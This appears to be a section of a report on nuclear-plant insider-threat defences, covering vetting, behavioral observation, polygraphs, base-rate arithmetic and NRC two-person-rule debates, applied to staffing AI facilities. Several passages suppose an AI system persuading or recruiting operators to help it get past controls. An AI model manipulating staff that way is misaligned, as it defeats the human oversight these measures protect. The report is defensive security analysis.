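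Trainees learn the policy, how to recognize illegal drugs, and how alcohol, medicines, stress and fatigue can affect a person's work. They must be able to notice a decline in performance or a change in behavior, know what to do about it, and score at least 80 percent on an exam. The June proposal would change refresher training from every 12 months to every 24, unless audits or mistakes showed a need for it sooner.

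The NRC's *Best Practices for Behavioral Observation Programs at Operating Power Reactors* (2014) points out that this training list, in section 26.29, leaves out criminal and terrorist behavior. Other NRC guidance partly fills the gap by suggesting that staff be trained to report a colleague who asks about security beyond the needs of the job, turns up in the wrong part of the plant without a good explanation, or disappears from work. It also suggests that they report threatening opinions, uncharacteristic carelessness, and physical signs of tampering such as cut wires or misaligned breakers.

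Staff must report concerns to a supervisor, the reviewing official or another designated manager. The reviewing official then reassesses the reported person's access, and must take it away if the report casts doubt on their trustworthiness or reliability. If someone appears impaired, the plant must immediately take them off work covered by the rules. A for-cause test may follow, and a qualified professional must assess the person's fitness for duty face to face.

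The NRC is moving to allow more use of video in this process. Under the June proposal, the professional could meet the person by video if someone with the right training were in the room with them to notice things like the smell of alcohol. According to the NRC, a rule for newer reactors already allows colleagues to do behavioral observation by live video when necessary. The law firm Pillsbury writes that the June proposal and a separate one for very small reactors would together expand remote fitness assessments. These arrangements could help an AI facility supervise administrators who work from home. But a video call shows only what happens during the call, and an employee with something to hide can prepare for it.

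People can also report themselves. Plants must offer an employee assistance program with confidential counseling and referral for problems that might affect someone's work. Program staff can tell the plant when a person is likely to harm themselves or others, or has been impaired at work and has a continuing substance abuse disorder. The NRC wants access officials to work closely with these counselors without making employees think they will lose their jobs if they ask for help. This is difficult because employees with the most useful information to disclose, such as a blackmail threat, may also risk the most by coming forward.

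### Do people report what they see?

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Best Practices* report reviews published research and compares the rules, procedures, roles and training of ten sets of observation programs. These include programs for nuclear weapons workers, diplomats, airport passengers, university staff and drivers who might be on drugs. The report does not test whether observers at any nuclear plant could tell a dangerous colleague from a harmless one.

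The NRC report recommends 18 practices. It advises plants to define the behavior they are worried about, collect observations from several people over time, and keep records so that someone can connect incidents that look trivial alone. It also recommends protecting people who report concerns, particularly junior staff who may be afraid to report a superior. It calls for independent reviews and measures of performance, but notes that success is hard to measure in a program meant to deter. Most of this advice is sensible, but it covers how to organize a program and includes little about how much a well-organized program would catch.

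Among programs that people have tried to validate, the best comparison is the Transportation Security Administration's use of officers to spot suspicious passengers by their behavior in American airports, and the evidence for it is discouraging. Congress's audit office found in 2010 that the agency had deployed the officers nationwide without first validating the science. In 2013 the office called a later validation study a useful start but found its methods still too weak. The Oak Ridge researchers were more hopeful about similar methods in Israel, where they reported four decades without a hijacking or airport-based attack. But Israeli airports also have many other defenses, so that record doesn't show how much the observers contributed.

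Knowing what their colleagues are normally like gives nuclear workers one clear advantage over airport officers. The advantage is smaller with contractors, who account for most violations and may leave before anyone knows them well.

Even a worker who notices something may assume that someone else will report it. The report calls this "social shirking", a term from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Suppose ten colleagues notice the same odd behavior, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 89 percent. If each relies on the others and the individual chance falls to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report drops to 40 percent.

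The report's main example of the problem is the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 witnesses supposedly watched without helping. Later research showed that this story was badly exaggerated. People do sometimes leave it to others to act, but a mistaken account of a street murder is poor evidence of how often trained nuclear workers do so.

The best available numbers come from for-cause tests. According to the NRC, plants carried out 883 of these in 2000, and 138 were positive. That is about 16 percent, or forty times the rate for random tests, so the people who raised the suspicions were clearly noticing real signs of drug or alcohol use. But they were wrong about drugs and alcohol five times out of six, although some of the people who tested negative may have been ill or exhausted.

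In the same year, random tests identified 204 people, more than tests prompted by suspicion did. Presumably most of their colleagues had reported nothing. Those colleagues may not have been negligent, since a urine test can detect marijuana long after its effects wear off, so there may have been nothing to see. The figures do not show how many for-cause tests began with a coworker rather than a supervisor or a guard at the gate.

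No published study appears to have measured how often nuclear workers report concerning behavior they see, either before the Oak Ridge report or since. Plants already test their laboratories with disguised samples, and they could test their staff in a similar way. With management's approval, a volunteer could ask several colleagues how the door alarms work, or linger in a room without a work reason to be there, and the plant could count the reports. An AI facility should probably run such a trial before it relies on behavioral observation for anything important.

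### Impairment and disloyalty

Drug tests, alcohol tests and work-hour limits deal with impairment, but someone who intends to betray the plant may be sober, well rested and excellent at the job. The NRC report warns that a dedicated terrorist will avoid drugs and alcohol and "will appear average or above average". It concludes that an ordinary testing program will not detect such a person, and that plants also need behavioral observation and an insider mitigation program.

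The report also finds that observation programs have good indicators for drugs, alcohol and mental illness, but not for terrorism. The research it reviews found no single terrorist personality and no visible traits that identify terrorists. Some authors suggest isolation and an uncompromising ideology as warning signs. According to the report, these are worth teaching but hard to turn into a working program. Many harmless people are also lonely or dogmatic. Behavioral observation is likely to produce more false positives than drug testing because it is subjective, according to the report, which recommends a second reviewer where practical.

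Behavioral observation can therefore detect disloyalty only when it changes conduct, and some forms of corruption change conduct more than others. An operator whose family has been threatened may be frightened, distracted or absent, and colleagues who know the signs of stress have a fair chance of noticing. Someone who has taken a bribe can behave normally as long as they don't spend the money. An operator persuaded by an AI system may even become calmer and more conscientious.

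An insider at a nuclear plant who wants to understand the alarms may have to ask someone, and asking can expose them. At an AI facility, an insider could ask the AI system instead, and if this looked like ordinary work, colleagues would have nothing to report.

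## How well does vetting catch nuclear insiders?

Nobody publishes a count of the insiders whom nuclear vetting has caught or missed. In most public cases something went wrong, because a plant that turns away a dangerous applicant has little reason to announce it. These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show which checks had a chance to stop someone.

### People who had passed the checks

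On May 7, 1979, staff inspecting new fuel at the Surry plant in Virginia found that somebody had tampered with the plastic liners on 62 of 64 fuel assemblies and poured a white crystalline substance over the fuel. The company's first analysis pointed to sodium hydroxide (lye), according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). The fuel was in a locked, alarmed building that people could enter only with a coded card, which the company issued after a background screening.

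A month later, two employees training as reactor operators held a press conference and said they had done it, The Texas Observer reported. One had served aboard ship in the Navy's nuclear program, according to Resner. The company had screened and passed both men, but there may have been nothing to find. Their complaint was about safety at Surry itself, so they probably formed it after they started work.

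In 1982 an insider at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant set off explosives he had placed directly on the steel head of a reactor's pressure vessel, according to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). The plant had not yet begun operating. The insider, Rodney Wilkinson, was a fencing champion working with the African National Congress (ANC), which was then fighting apartheid. Bunn and Sagan do not describe how the plant had screened him. A check on his political contacts might have found something, but he was white, and apartheid officials who worried about the ANC may not have suspected a white sportsman.

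Vetting did not help to solve a case of suspected sabotage at Doel 4, a nuclear reactor in Belgium. In August 2014, a leak of 65,000 liters of oil badly damaged the reactor's steam turbine. A spokesman for the plant's French parent company said there had been "an intentional manipulation", while prosecutors would neither confirm sabotage nor rule it out. Resner puts the repairs at about $37 million, and the plant was expected to stay offline until the end of the year. The authorities have never publicly named a culprit. If it was an insider, as seems likely, that person had presumably passed the Belgian checks.

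A smaller incident at the San Onofre plant in California in 2012 was also hard to explain. While the plant was shut down, staff found engine coolant in the oil of a backup diesel generator, which would have failed if needed. The company found evidence of possible tampering, and Bunn and Sagan treat the incident as apparent insider sabotage.

### What colleagues heard

Two American cases are better tests of behavioral observation, because in both of them coworkers heard something alarming.

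Sharif Mobley worked at five nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, carrying supplies and doing maintenance. He had unescorted access, though not to vital areas. Bunn and Sagan, citing an NRC report, write that he called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out "if a holy war comes". The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently no one reported these remarks. Authorities in Yemen arrested him in March 2010 on suspicion of working with al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape.

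He never harmed a plant, as far as anyone knows. The plants relied on coworkers to report remarks like his, which would not appear in a credit report or criminal record, but a coworker who heard only one of them could have taken it for a bad joke. The case prompted members of Congress to ask for a review, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended changes that included training in behavioral observation.

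The second case involved two senior reactor operators at the Dresden plant in Illinois, who belonged to the critical group. In mid-July 2011 Michael Buhrman and another operator began planning to rob an armored car and looked for people to help, according to the NRC's *In the Matter of Michael J. Buhrman* (2013). The robbery never happened, but on May 9, 2012, police caught Buhrman after he hijacked a car at gunpoint. He fled the country while on bail, and a court sentenced him in his absence to 40 years in prison. The Daily Herald's *DuPage carjacker who fled country now in custody* later reported that he was awaiting return to Illinois. The other operator, Landon Brittain, also faced criminal charges, according to Nuclear Street's *NRC bans former Dresden operators from nuclear sites after robbery plot* (2013).

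The plot lasted almost ten months before the carjacking, and at least one person outside it knew. The NRC's *Confirmatory Order* (2013) lists four apparent failures to report. An equipment operator whom Buhrman and Brittain had tried to recruit told no supervisor. Brittain did not report Buhrman for recruiting him, and Buhrman did not report Brittain for going along with it. Finally, two reactor operators told a senior operator about an equipment operator's questionable behavior, but the senior operator failed to pass this on promptly to a reviewing official.

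Exelon, the plant's owner, settled the matter through mediation without a penalty. It changed its procedures to make clear that staff should report crimes planned or committed away from the plant, and agreed to check within 18 months whether staff remembered this.

The Buhrman case is probably the closest in the nuclear record to someone recruiting mandated operators with money. Buhrman offered colleagues a share in a crime, and the one who seems not to have joined didn't report it. A recruiter who approaches ten operators takes a large risk if people who refuse usually report the offer, but a much smaller one if they usually stay silent.

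Silence of this kind is common outside nuclear plants too. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) describes a survey at a large energy company in which employees were less likely to intervene if the person was senior, if they doubted their report would stay confidential, or if they did not know how to make one. The main barriers were uncertainty about what they had seen and what to do about it. The survey asked people what they would do, and they may well intervene less often in practice.

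### People whom vetting stopped

Muhammad Abdulazeez is the best-known person whom a nuclear plant turned away. Resner notes that the plant denied him access in 2013. Two years later he shot and killed five American servicemen in Chattanooga, Tennessee. News reports at the time attributed the denial to a failed drug test, so the plant apparently suspected him of nothing worse than drug use.

This is easy to overinterpret. Plants recorded 1,100 positive drug and alcohol tests in 2021, and among that many people every year, a few are likely to do something terrible for unrelated reasons. But people who break one serious rule may be more likely than average to break others. If so, drug testing removes some dangerous people even though it doesn't measure loyalty.

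Resner also mentions a security guard who was an active member of an outlaw motorcycle gang. Access authorization staff interviewed him about his affiliations, and he never came back to work, without anyone having to prove that he was planning anything.

### The habit of trusting vetted colleagues

Bunn and Sagan think belief in vetting can itself do harm. Their guide, a version of which appears in their 2016 book *Insider Threats*, draws ten lessons from failures in nuclear plants, armies, banks and intelligence agencies. The first is not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organizations. Casinos and diamond mines expect some employees to steal. But organizations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite encourage loyalty and pride, and their managers can come to believe that screening has eliminated the insider threat.

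Their main example is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, in 1984. After she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused for political reasons, and two of the guards, one of them a longstanding favorite, killed her. The officer in charge of her security later said that the reorganized protection was meant to stop an attack from outside.

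The example is uncomfortable because the officials' proposal would have punished every Sikh guard for his religion. Bunn and Sagan use the example to warn against the "halo effect", in which people assume that a colleague they like is also trustworthy.

Their second lesson is that background checks often miss signs of trouble, and that even a trustworthy person can become an insider later. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves took the families of two bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. A court later acquitted one of the managers of being a willing participant. The bank could not have learned from either man's past how he would act with his family in danger.

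Bunn and Sagan's third lesson is that people can ignore even glaring warnings. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed thirteen people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, he had defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years and exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist. Yet his written evaluations were all positive. Removing him would have taken much work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. An official investigating the emails read the evaluations, interviewed nobody, and concluded that Hasan was doing research. Nuclear plants ask supervisors for annual reviews, and a reviewing official who relies on them could make the same mistake.

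Two further warnings from Bunn and Sagan seem especially relevant to AI facilities. The first is against planning for only one insider at a time. Insider conspiracies made up about 10 percent of cases in one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear facilities, but none of the nuclear security specialists they surveyed rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. The second is against screening only for malice. A worker at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania allegedly put a virus into its control system to show that security needed improving and to earn a reward. An operator who helped an AI system because it seemed right would answer questions about loyalty with a clear conscience.

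Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* is a collection of failures, so it can show how trusted people got past checks, but not how often the same checks worked or whether the organizations that failed were more complacent than others. Bunn and Sagan say that serious insider threats may well be rare in nuclear security.

### Four real insiders among 504

Vetting has trouble finding insiders mainly because they are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, 5 of whom would betray it. Its check catches 80 percent of betrayers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, which would be very good for any test of loyalty. The check would flag 4 betrayers and about 500 loyal staff.

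- Among the 5 betrayers, the check flags 0.80 × 5 = 4.
- Among the 9,995 others, it flags 0.05 × 9,995, or about 500.
- It flags about 504 people in total, so the chance that a flagged person is a betrayer is 4 in 504, or about 0.8 percent.

If the company fired everyone the check flagged, it would lose 500 harmless people and four dangerous ones, and would still employ the fifth dangerous person. Investigating each flagged person for a further 40 hours would take about ten investigators working full time for a year. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the check could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 2,500.

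The check still makes the workforce nearly five times safer, as measured by the chance that a given member of staff is a betrayer. That chance is 1 in 2,000 before the check and about 1 in 9,500 among the 9,496 people who pass. Even so, the vetted workforce is not safe if one person can do enough damage.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose the company gives the 504 people another test with the same error rates. It would flag about 28 of them, including 3 real betrayers, and the company could feasibly investigate 28 people properly. But it would now have missed about two betrayers instead of one. Real checks are also rarely independent. A psychologist, a supervisor and a reviewing official who all rely on the same personal history may all make the same mistake.

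This also explains why colleagues who are quite good at noticing drug use may be poor at noticing betrayal. About 16 percent of the tests that plants carried out on suspicion in 2000 were positive, which was possible because drug and alcohol problems are fairly common. If colleagues were just as observant but the problem were much rarer, nearly all of their suspicions would be wrong.

Bunn and Sagan report that in a study of sabotage of computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97 percent of the insiders had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. That does not mean a company could stop nearly all saboteurs by acting on such worries, because the study started with known saboteurs and did not measure how many harmless employees also worry their colleagues. If one in ten employees worried a colleague, a company of 10,000 with five saboteurs would have about 1,000 such employees, probably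 including all five saboteurs.

At an AI facility with 60 mandated operators, a check with the same rates would flag about three harmless operators and have only a 2 or 3 percent chance of flagging a real betrayer. A manager there might see only false positives in an entire career. People stop responding to alarms like that. When an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee in 2012, they set off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking.

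### Polygraphs and personality tests

A more accurate test would ease this problem, and governments have worked hard to find one. The best-studied candidate is the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. The access authorization rule does not require plants to use it, but the Energy Department has used it on staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Academies, which advise the U.S. government on science, found that polygraph tests about a specific event, such as a theft, could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance, though well below perfection. Screening is harder because the examiner has to ask general questions and does not know whether anything happened. The review concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for employee security screening.

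It illustrated the problem with an imaginary group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. An examiner who set the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold until only 39 loyal employees failed would let 8 of the 10 spies pass. The table shows these figures beside the check described above.

| Check | People tested | Betrayers among them | People flagged | Betrayers flagged |
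|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary check | 10,000 | 5 | 504 | 4 |
| Second, independent check on those flagged | 504 | 4 | 28 | 3 |
| Polygraph, low threshold | 10,000 | 10 | 1,606 | 8 |
| Polygraph, high threshold | 10,000 | 10 | 41 | 2 |

Even these figures hold only if the spies do nothing to beat the test. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, passed his polygraph tests. Robert Hanssen, who did the same inside the FBI, avoided job moves that would have required one, according to Bunn and Sagan. He also searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

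Research on personality tests is somewhat more encouraging for ordinary misconduct. Employers have long used "integrity tests", which ask about attitudes to theft and rule-breaking or measure traits such as conscientiousness. A 2012 meta-analysis by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined 104 studies of these tests. The correlation between test scores and bad behavior at work was 0.42 when employees reported their own behavior, but only 0.15 when the data came from employers' records. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) The second figure is more relevant to security, since people who answer the test frankly will probably report their own misconduct frankly too. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in behavior.

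Those tests dealt with common problems such as theft and absence. Sabotage and betrayal are so rare that a test for them would be hard to validate. If 5 people in 10,000 would betray their employer, researchers would have to test 40,000 people and follow them for years to find 20 betrayers. The test for mental disorder that nuclear plants use should find some people who are seriously unwell, but there is little reason to expect it to find a mentally stable person who would take a bribe.

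The military's record suggests that psychological screening can miss severe problems too. Schouten, a psychiatrist, cites a 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where just over 1,000 service members were certified as reliable for work with nuclear weapons. Within one year, certified people committed two murders, a murder-suicide and a suicide. Schouten also writes that newer methods, such as analyzing employees' language for signs of malice, are still unproven.

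### Deterrence and the missing saboteurs

This arithmetic treats vetting only as a way to detect betrayers, and defenders of vetting can fairly reply that it has other uses. It may deter people from applying or from trying to recruit staff. It also removes people with known problems such as addiction, unpaid debts or a history of fraud. Many of the 500 false positives in the example would be people who were vulnerable to bribery but had not yet been offered a bribe.

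In a chapter of Bunn and Sagan's 2016 book that Schouten summarizes, Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Dæhli found that the difficulty of recruiting insiders at nuclear facilities seems to have deterred terrorists. They describe four ways terrorists could get inside help: a group could place one of its members in a job, a group could approach an employee, an employee could contact a group, or an employee could act alone.

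Background checks are best suited to stopping a group from placing one of its own members, who may already have a suspicious past. They are much less effective against employees who change after they are hired, and Schouten reports that such people seem to be more common than those who join intending to do harm. He concludes that initial screening by itself has limited long-term value. This matters a lot for an AI facility, because an AI system would mostly be trying to influence existing employees.

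A low count of sabotage doesn't show how well vetting works. Nuclear plants have had strict vetting for decades, and no insider has caused a major release of radiation at an American one. Suppose that 10 in every million applicants would sabotage a plant, and that vetting stops none of them. Suppose instead that 100 in every million would, and that vetting stops 90 percent of them. Either way, 10 saboteurs per million applicants get in, and the plants' records look the same. Abolishing vetting would let in ten times as many saboteurs in the second case but make no difference in the first.

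Comparing sabotage rates over time does not reveal much about vetting either. According to Bunn and Sagan, an NRC study found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders. If such acts are rarer now, stricter vetting may be one reason. But plants have also added guards, cameras and alarms, and far fewer are under construction, so there are fewer large temporary workforces. Some sabotage may also be mistaken for an accident or equipment failure.

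The government could test how well vetting works by checking everyone denied access to nuclear plants over the past twenty years against later arrest records, and comparing them with people who narrowly passed. If the two groups had similar records, the checks would be adding little. If the rejected group had committed many more serious crimes, Abdulazeez's rejection would look less like a coincidence. No such study seems to have been published, but an AI facility with its own vetting program could plan one from the start.

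### Whose behavior looks suspicious

Behavioral observation depends on what observers think a dangerous person looks like. Nair, McAllister and Trentham (2023), in *Bias in Nuclear Security Implementation*, argue that American security staff have learned to picture the threat as foreign, usually Middle Eastern. White supremacists may therefore escape notice, even though some want to attack power plants to bring about social collapse. They also argue that checks on finances, criminal history and mental health can weigh more heavily on some groups than others, so that people with comfortable backgrounds are the easiest to clear.

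The most relevant example from Nair and colleagues is Ashli Babbitt, whom a police officer shot dead during the attack on the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021. She had been a security guard at the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland from 2015 to 2017. In that time someone sought two protective orders against her. A court acquitted her of related criminal charges. By 2016 she was also posting in support of conspiracy theories. Some people in the nuclear industry told Nair and colleagues that existing measures, properly applied, should have flagged her. Others were confident that the vetting was objective and reliable.

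The evidence for bias is suggestive but fairly thin. The study drew on workshops with 22 people, ten interviews and seven survey responses, and it did not measure whether colleagues report some groups more than others for the same behavior. Babbitt did nothing to the plant, and holding strange political opinions is not a crime. Mobley's case also fits the theory badly, because he was a Muslim who talked about holy war in the years after September 11, when observers supposedly had such a person in mind, and nobody seems to have reported him. Bunn and Sagan write that some officers held back in Hasan's case partly because they feared that disciplining a Muslim would look discriminatory.

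Still, the worry is reasonable, because biased observers would report more harmless people who seemed foreign or odd and overlook more dangerous people who seemed familiar. AI companies employ many people born abroad, and an observation program that mostly produced reports about them would waste investigators' time and lose the cooperation of the staff it relied on. A recruiter who knew about the bias could also choose operators whom observers would be less likely to suspect.

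### Rules that exist mainly on paper

Vetting can also fail because an organization never fully carries it out. The Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, set up an insider threat program in 2014 to coordinate existing measures, including security clearances and a reliability program for people who handle nuclear explosives. More than eight years later, the department still did not meet seven of the 26 minimum standards for federal insider threat programs, according to GAO's *DOE Should Take Actions to Fully Implement Insider Threat Program* (2023).

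The department did not require insider threat training every year, and could not fully confirm who had completed it. It did not monitor users on all of its classified networks, and officials did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had. The last annual report on the program covered 2017. That year the department recorded about 250 insider-related security incidents, around 100 of them serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system, but one person had accepted nearly $500,000 in bribes.

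Four sets of independent reviewers had given the Department of Energy about 50 findings and recommendations on its insider-threat program since 2015, but the department had no formal way of tracking its response. NASA, which it had hired to help, ended its review in October 2021 because so little had changed. GAO blamed the lack of progress partly on divided responsibility. The program's senior official worked in the security office, while the counterintelligence office controlled the analysis of incidents and reported separately to the secretary of energy. GAO also found that the department had never worked out what staff and money the program needed. The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations and described plans to carry them out.

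GAO did not show that these gaps had allowed any particular insider to escape detection, but they would make it harder to connect concerns from different offices. An AI company could easily develop similar gaps, with human resources, physical security and cybersecurity each holding part of the information about an operator.

Commercial nuclear plants seem to follow their own rules more closely, perhaps because an outside agency inspects them. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, 12 inspections of access authorization in 2025 produced two findings and 12 of fitness for duty produced one, while 26 cybersecurity inspections produced 41. The access and fitness-for-duty inspections check whether a plant carries out the required steps, but a plant could do so correctly and still admit someone like Mobley.

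Findings across all security inspections fell by 48 percent from 2024. The NRC attributes this largely to fewer problems in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but also to changes in how it inspects. Since June 2025, its inspectors have normally examined only the minimum required number of samples, so some of the decline may come from checking fewer samples.

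## What limits the harm a vetted person can do?

A plant that follows every vetting rule will still sometimes admit a person who later becomes a threat, so it also has to limit what that person can do inside. 10 CFR 73.55(b)(9) requires every plant's insider mitigation program to use several layers of protection to "minimize the potential for an insider" to defeat the plant's defenses against core damage and sabotage of spent fuel.

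The NRC describes one acceptable way to do this in Regulatory Guide 5.77, but plants may use other methods that satisfy the regulation. The public guide is incomplete because the NRC does not release the companion guides on insiders and physical protection, which contain sensitive security details.

### Access, searches and patrols

Plants first keep people away from equipment they have no reason to touch, using the vital-area lists that managers re-approve every 31 days. A person can't be listed just because they might need access in the future. But someone who would respond to an emergency at night or on a holiday may stay on a list even if they rarely go in. This exception is sensible, but a plant that applied it generously could end up with long lists.

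Redundant equipment makes these lists more useful. To cause a serious release, an attacker normally has to defeat everything in a target set. Suppose a target set consists of three pumps in three locked rooms, and any one pump can cool the reactor. An operator acting alone can disable the whole set only if he or she may enter all three rooms. The NRC advises plants to consider how important each item is and how easily someone could tamper with it. At least in its public guide, it does not advise them to prevent one person from being on the lists for every item in a target set.

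Guards search people for weapons, explosives and incendiary devices before letting them in. A good search might have found the explosives at Koeberg, but it would not stop an insider who plans to close a valve.

Patrols and inspections are meant to find that kind of tampering. Armed officers make random patrols of the accessible areas that contain target set equipment. Operators also look for tampering on their rounds each shift, especially on equipment that someone could disable by hand without the control room noticing. In 1983, an operator on a tour found the closed emergency valve up to eight and a half hours after someone closed it. If staff check a valve every eight hours, tampering at a random moment lasts four hours on average before they find it. An insider who knows the schedule can tamper right after a check and have nearly eight hours, which is a good reason to make some patrols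 random.

A plant may replace armed patrols with cameras and tamper sensors if these alert the guards quickly. The NRC recommends that each alert go to at least two members of the response force, presumably in case one is corrupt or inattentive.

Software tampering is harder to see than physical sabotage. The NRC warns that plants may struggle to identify the cause of a cyber incident, and that an insider may know how to manipulate systems in ways that are hard to detect. It suggests applying the controls in its cybersecurity guide, Regulatory Guide 5.71, to the computers that the critical group routinely uses, particularly those of IT staff.

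One of those controls is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can finish it alone. For example, one engineer might write a change to a control system and another might install it. Regulatory Guide 5.77 recommends neither separation of duties nor a two-person rule, which is surprising for a guide about insiders, although the confidential guides may cover them.

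The NRC does not treat physical measures as a substitute for vetting. It tells plants not to let people keep their access after questionable behavior, because the plants would then be relying on searches, patrols and locks alone.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 26 proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would let plants choose how they search people, vehicles and materials, as long as their methods met general performance criteria. It would also turn detailed rules on access to different parts of the plant into voluntary guidance. A reactor whose design alone left no achievable target set would be exempt from most of section 73.55, apparently including the insider mitigation program.

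The proposed text also lets a plant suspend any security measure in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it and no adequate alternative is apparent. Approval from one licensed senior operator is enough. Requiring a second approval could delay firefighters at a locked door, but an insider in that job could invent an emergency.

### Where two people must be present

A two-person rule prevents anyone from performing a sensitive act or entering a sensitive place alone. The Energy Department has used one for decades at sites that hold nuclear material. Allison Macfarlane wrote in her *Notation Vote Response Sheet* as NRC chairman that the department requires two authorized people who have a clear view of each other or of the material and can "positively detect unauthorized actions". A guard watching an engineer reprogram a relay would not meet that requirement if the guard could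 not tell a safe setting from a dangerous one.

No public NRC regulation imposes a general two-person rule in the vital areas of reactors. Control room staffing rules come close, requiring a senior operator in the control room and a licensed operator at the controls while a reactor is running. These rules exist mainly for safety, but they also make it harder for one operator to do something strange unobserved. A non-licensed operator can still walk through the plant alone.

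The NRC staff proposed a broader rule in 2011, but only for plants that process nuclear fuel. The NRC sorts these into three categories. Category I plants are the most attractive to someone who wants a bomb because of how much highly enriched uranium or plutonium they hold. Two were operating in 2013, making fuel for the Navy and for research reactors. Category II plants hold material of moderate strategic significance, and none were operating then. Category III includes uranium enrichment plants and the factories that make fuel for ordinary power reactors.

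The proposal would have required two people to be present for certain tasks, such as moving material, sealing containers and taking inventory. Both would have needed the plant's authorization and enough knowledge to tell whether the other was following the correct procedure. The staff left out power reactors because their fuel assemblies are too large and heavy for someone to remove unnoticed. This is a good argument about theft, but it has little bearing on sabotage, which an insider could commit by closing a valve.

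### The dispute over the NRC's decision

The NRC's commissioners at first agreed to publish the proposal, including the two-person rule, for public comment, but reversed that decision in 2013. Their main stated objection was procedural. Under the NRC's "backfit" rule, the agency must generally show that a new requirement for existing plants would add substantial protection and that this protection justifies the cost. The commissioners had told the staff to do this analysis or explain why an exception applied. The staff replied that the rule did not apply, partly because earlier changes to the accounting regulations had only involved collecting and reporting information.

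Macfarlane disagreed. She thought a two-person rule would be useful at all three categories of plant, mainly because it would reduce the risk from insiders. But she blocked it because a rule that reduced this risk would change how plants operated as well as what they wrote down, so the staff had to justify it as a backfit. Another commissioner, Kristine Svinicki, was more skeptical. In a vote sheet the NRC published with Macfarlane's, she questioned whether the rule was justified when nobody had analyzed its security benefit.

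On May 10, 2013, the Commission told the staff to carry out the backfit analysis or, if that would take much longer, to drop the two-person rule and consider it in a future rulemaking (Bates, 2013, *Staff Requirements*), and the staff dropped the rule.

Lyman (2013), in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*, found this "difficult to comprehend". He reported staff estimates that the rule would cost $165,000 at the two Category I plants and a third then under construction, and about $550,000 at eight less sensitive facilities. He acknowledged that a two-person rule cannot fully protect against a conspiracy, but argued that it would make one harder to carry out, even for a small group. He also noted that the National Security Agency had apparently lacked such a rule for highly classified information until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets.

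Lyman argued that a numerical cost-benefit analysis made no sense when the benefit was preventing the theft of material for a nuclear weapon. This seems too pessimistic. If such a theft would do $100 billion of damage, a measure costing $165,000 would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a theft by about 1 in 600,000. Nobody knows the true reduction, but it is easy to argue that it would be larger. The Commission was entitled to ask for an analysis, and a simple one might well have supported Lyman's side.

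He warned that the postponement might last forever. The staff continued with the rest of the package and eventually produced a backfit evaluation for it, but the Commission rejected the draft final rule in April 2019. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019) directed the staff to end the project and study its history for lessons. The public notice of this decision, *Amendments to Material Control and Accounting Regulations* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2019), describes industry complaints about other parts of the package but does not mention the two-person rule.

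### Stricter programs for people near nuclear weapons

The Energy Department vets the people closest to nuclear weapons more often than the NRC requires plants to vet reactor operators. Its Human Reliability Program, under 10 CFR Part 712, covers people who work on nuclear explosives or have access to Category I quantities of nuclear material, and those who guard and transport them. They need a high-level security clearance. Each year they go through a supervisor's review, a security review and a medical assessment that includes a psychological interview. They repeat a written psychological test every three years, and a counterintelligence evaluation may include a polygraph.

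Everyone in the program takes at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every 12 months, while most reactor staff have no random test in a given year.

Supervisors who have reason to doubt someone's reliability must take that person off sensitive work immediately. A more senior official then decides whether to restore or revoke the person's certification, and the person can challenge a revocation. The regulation treats temporary removal as a precaution and not a punishment. This distinction is useful because a supervisor who thinks removal will ruin a colleague's career may wait for more evidence.

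Annual checks have not prevented all misconduct. In 2010 the department's inspector general reported 16 alcohol-related incidents over three years in the office that transports nuclear weapons, whose agents belong to the program. Two happened during overnight stops on missions. No weapon was lost, but the department had recently checked these agents for alcohol problems.

The Department of Energy has since tried to improve how its offices share concerns about staff. Its *Insider Threat Program* (2024) replaced the 2014 order that had set up the program GAO criticized. Local working groups must now include staff from physical security, personnel security, cybersecurity, counterintelligence and human resources. A central office combines their information and monitors activity on classified systems. But some of the old division remains, because the intelligence office still has the first right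 to decide whether a concern is a counterintelligence matter, and such matters stay in its own channels.

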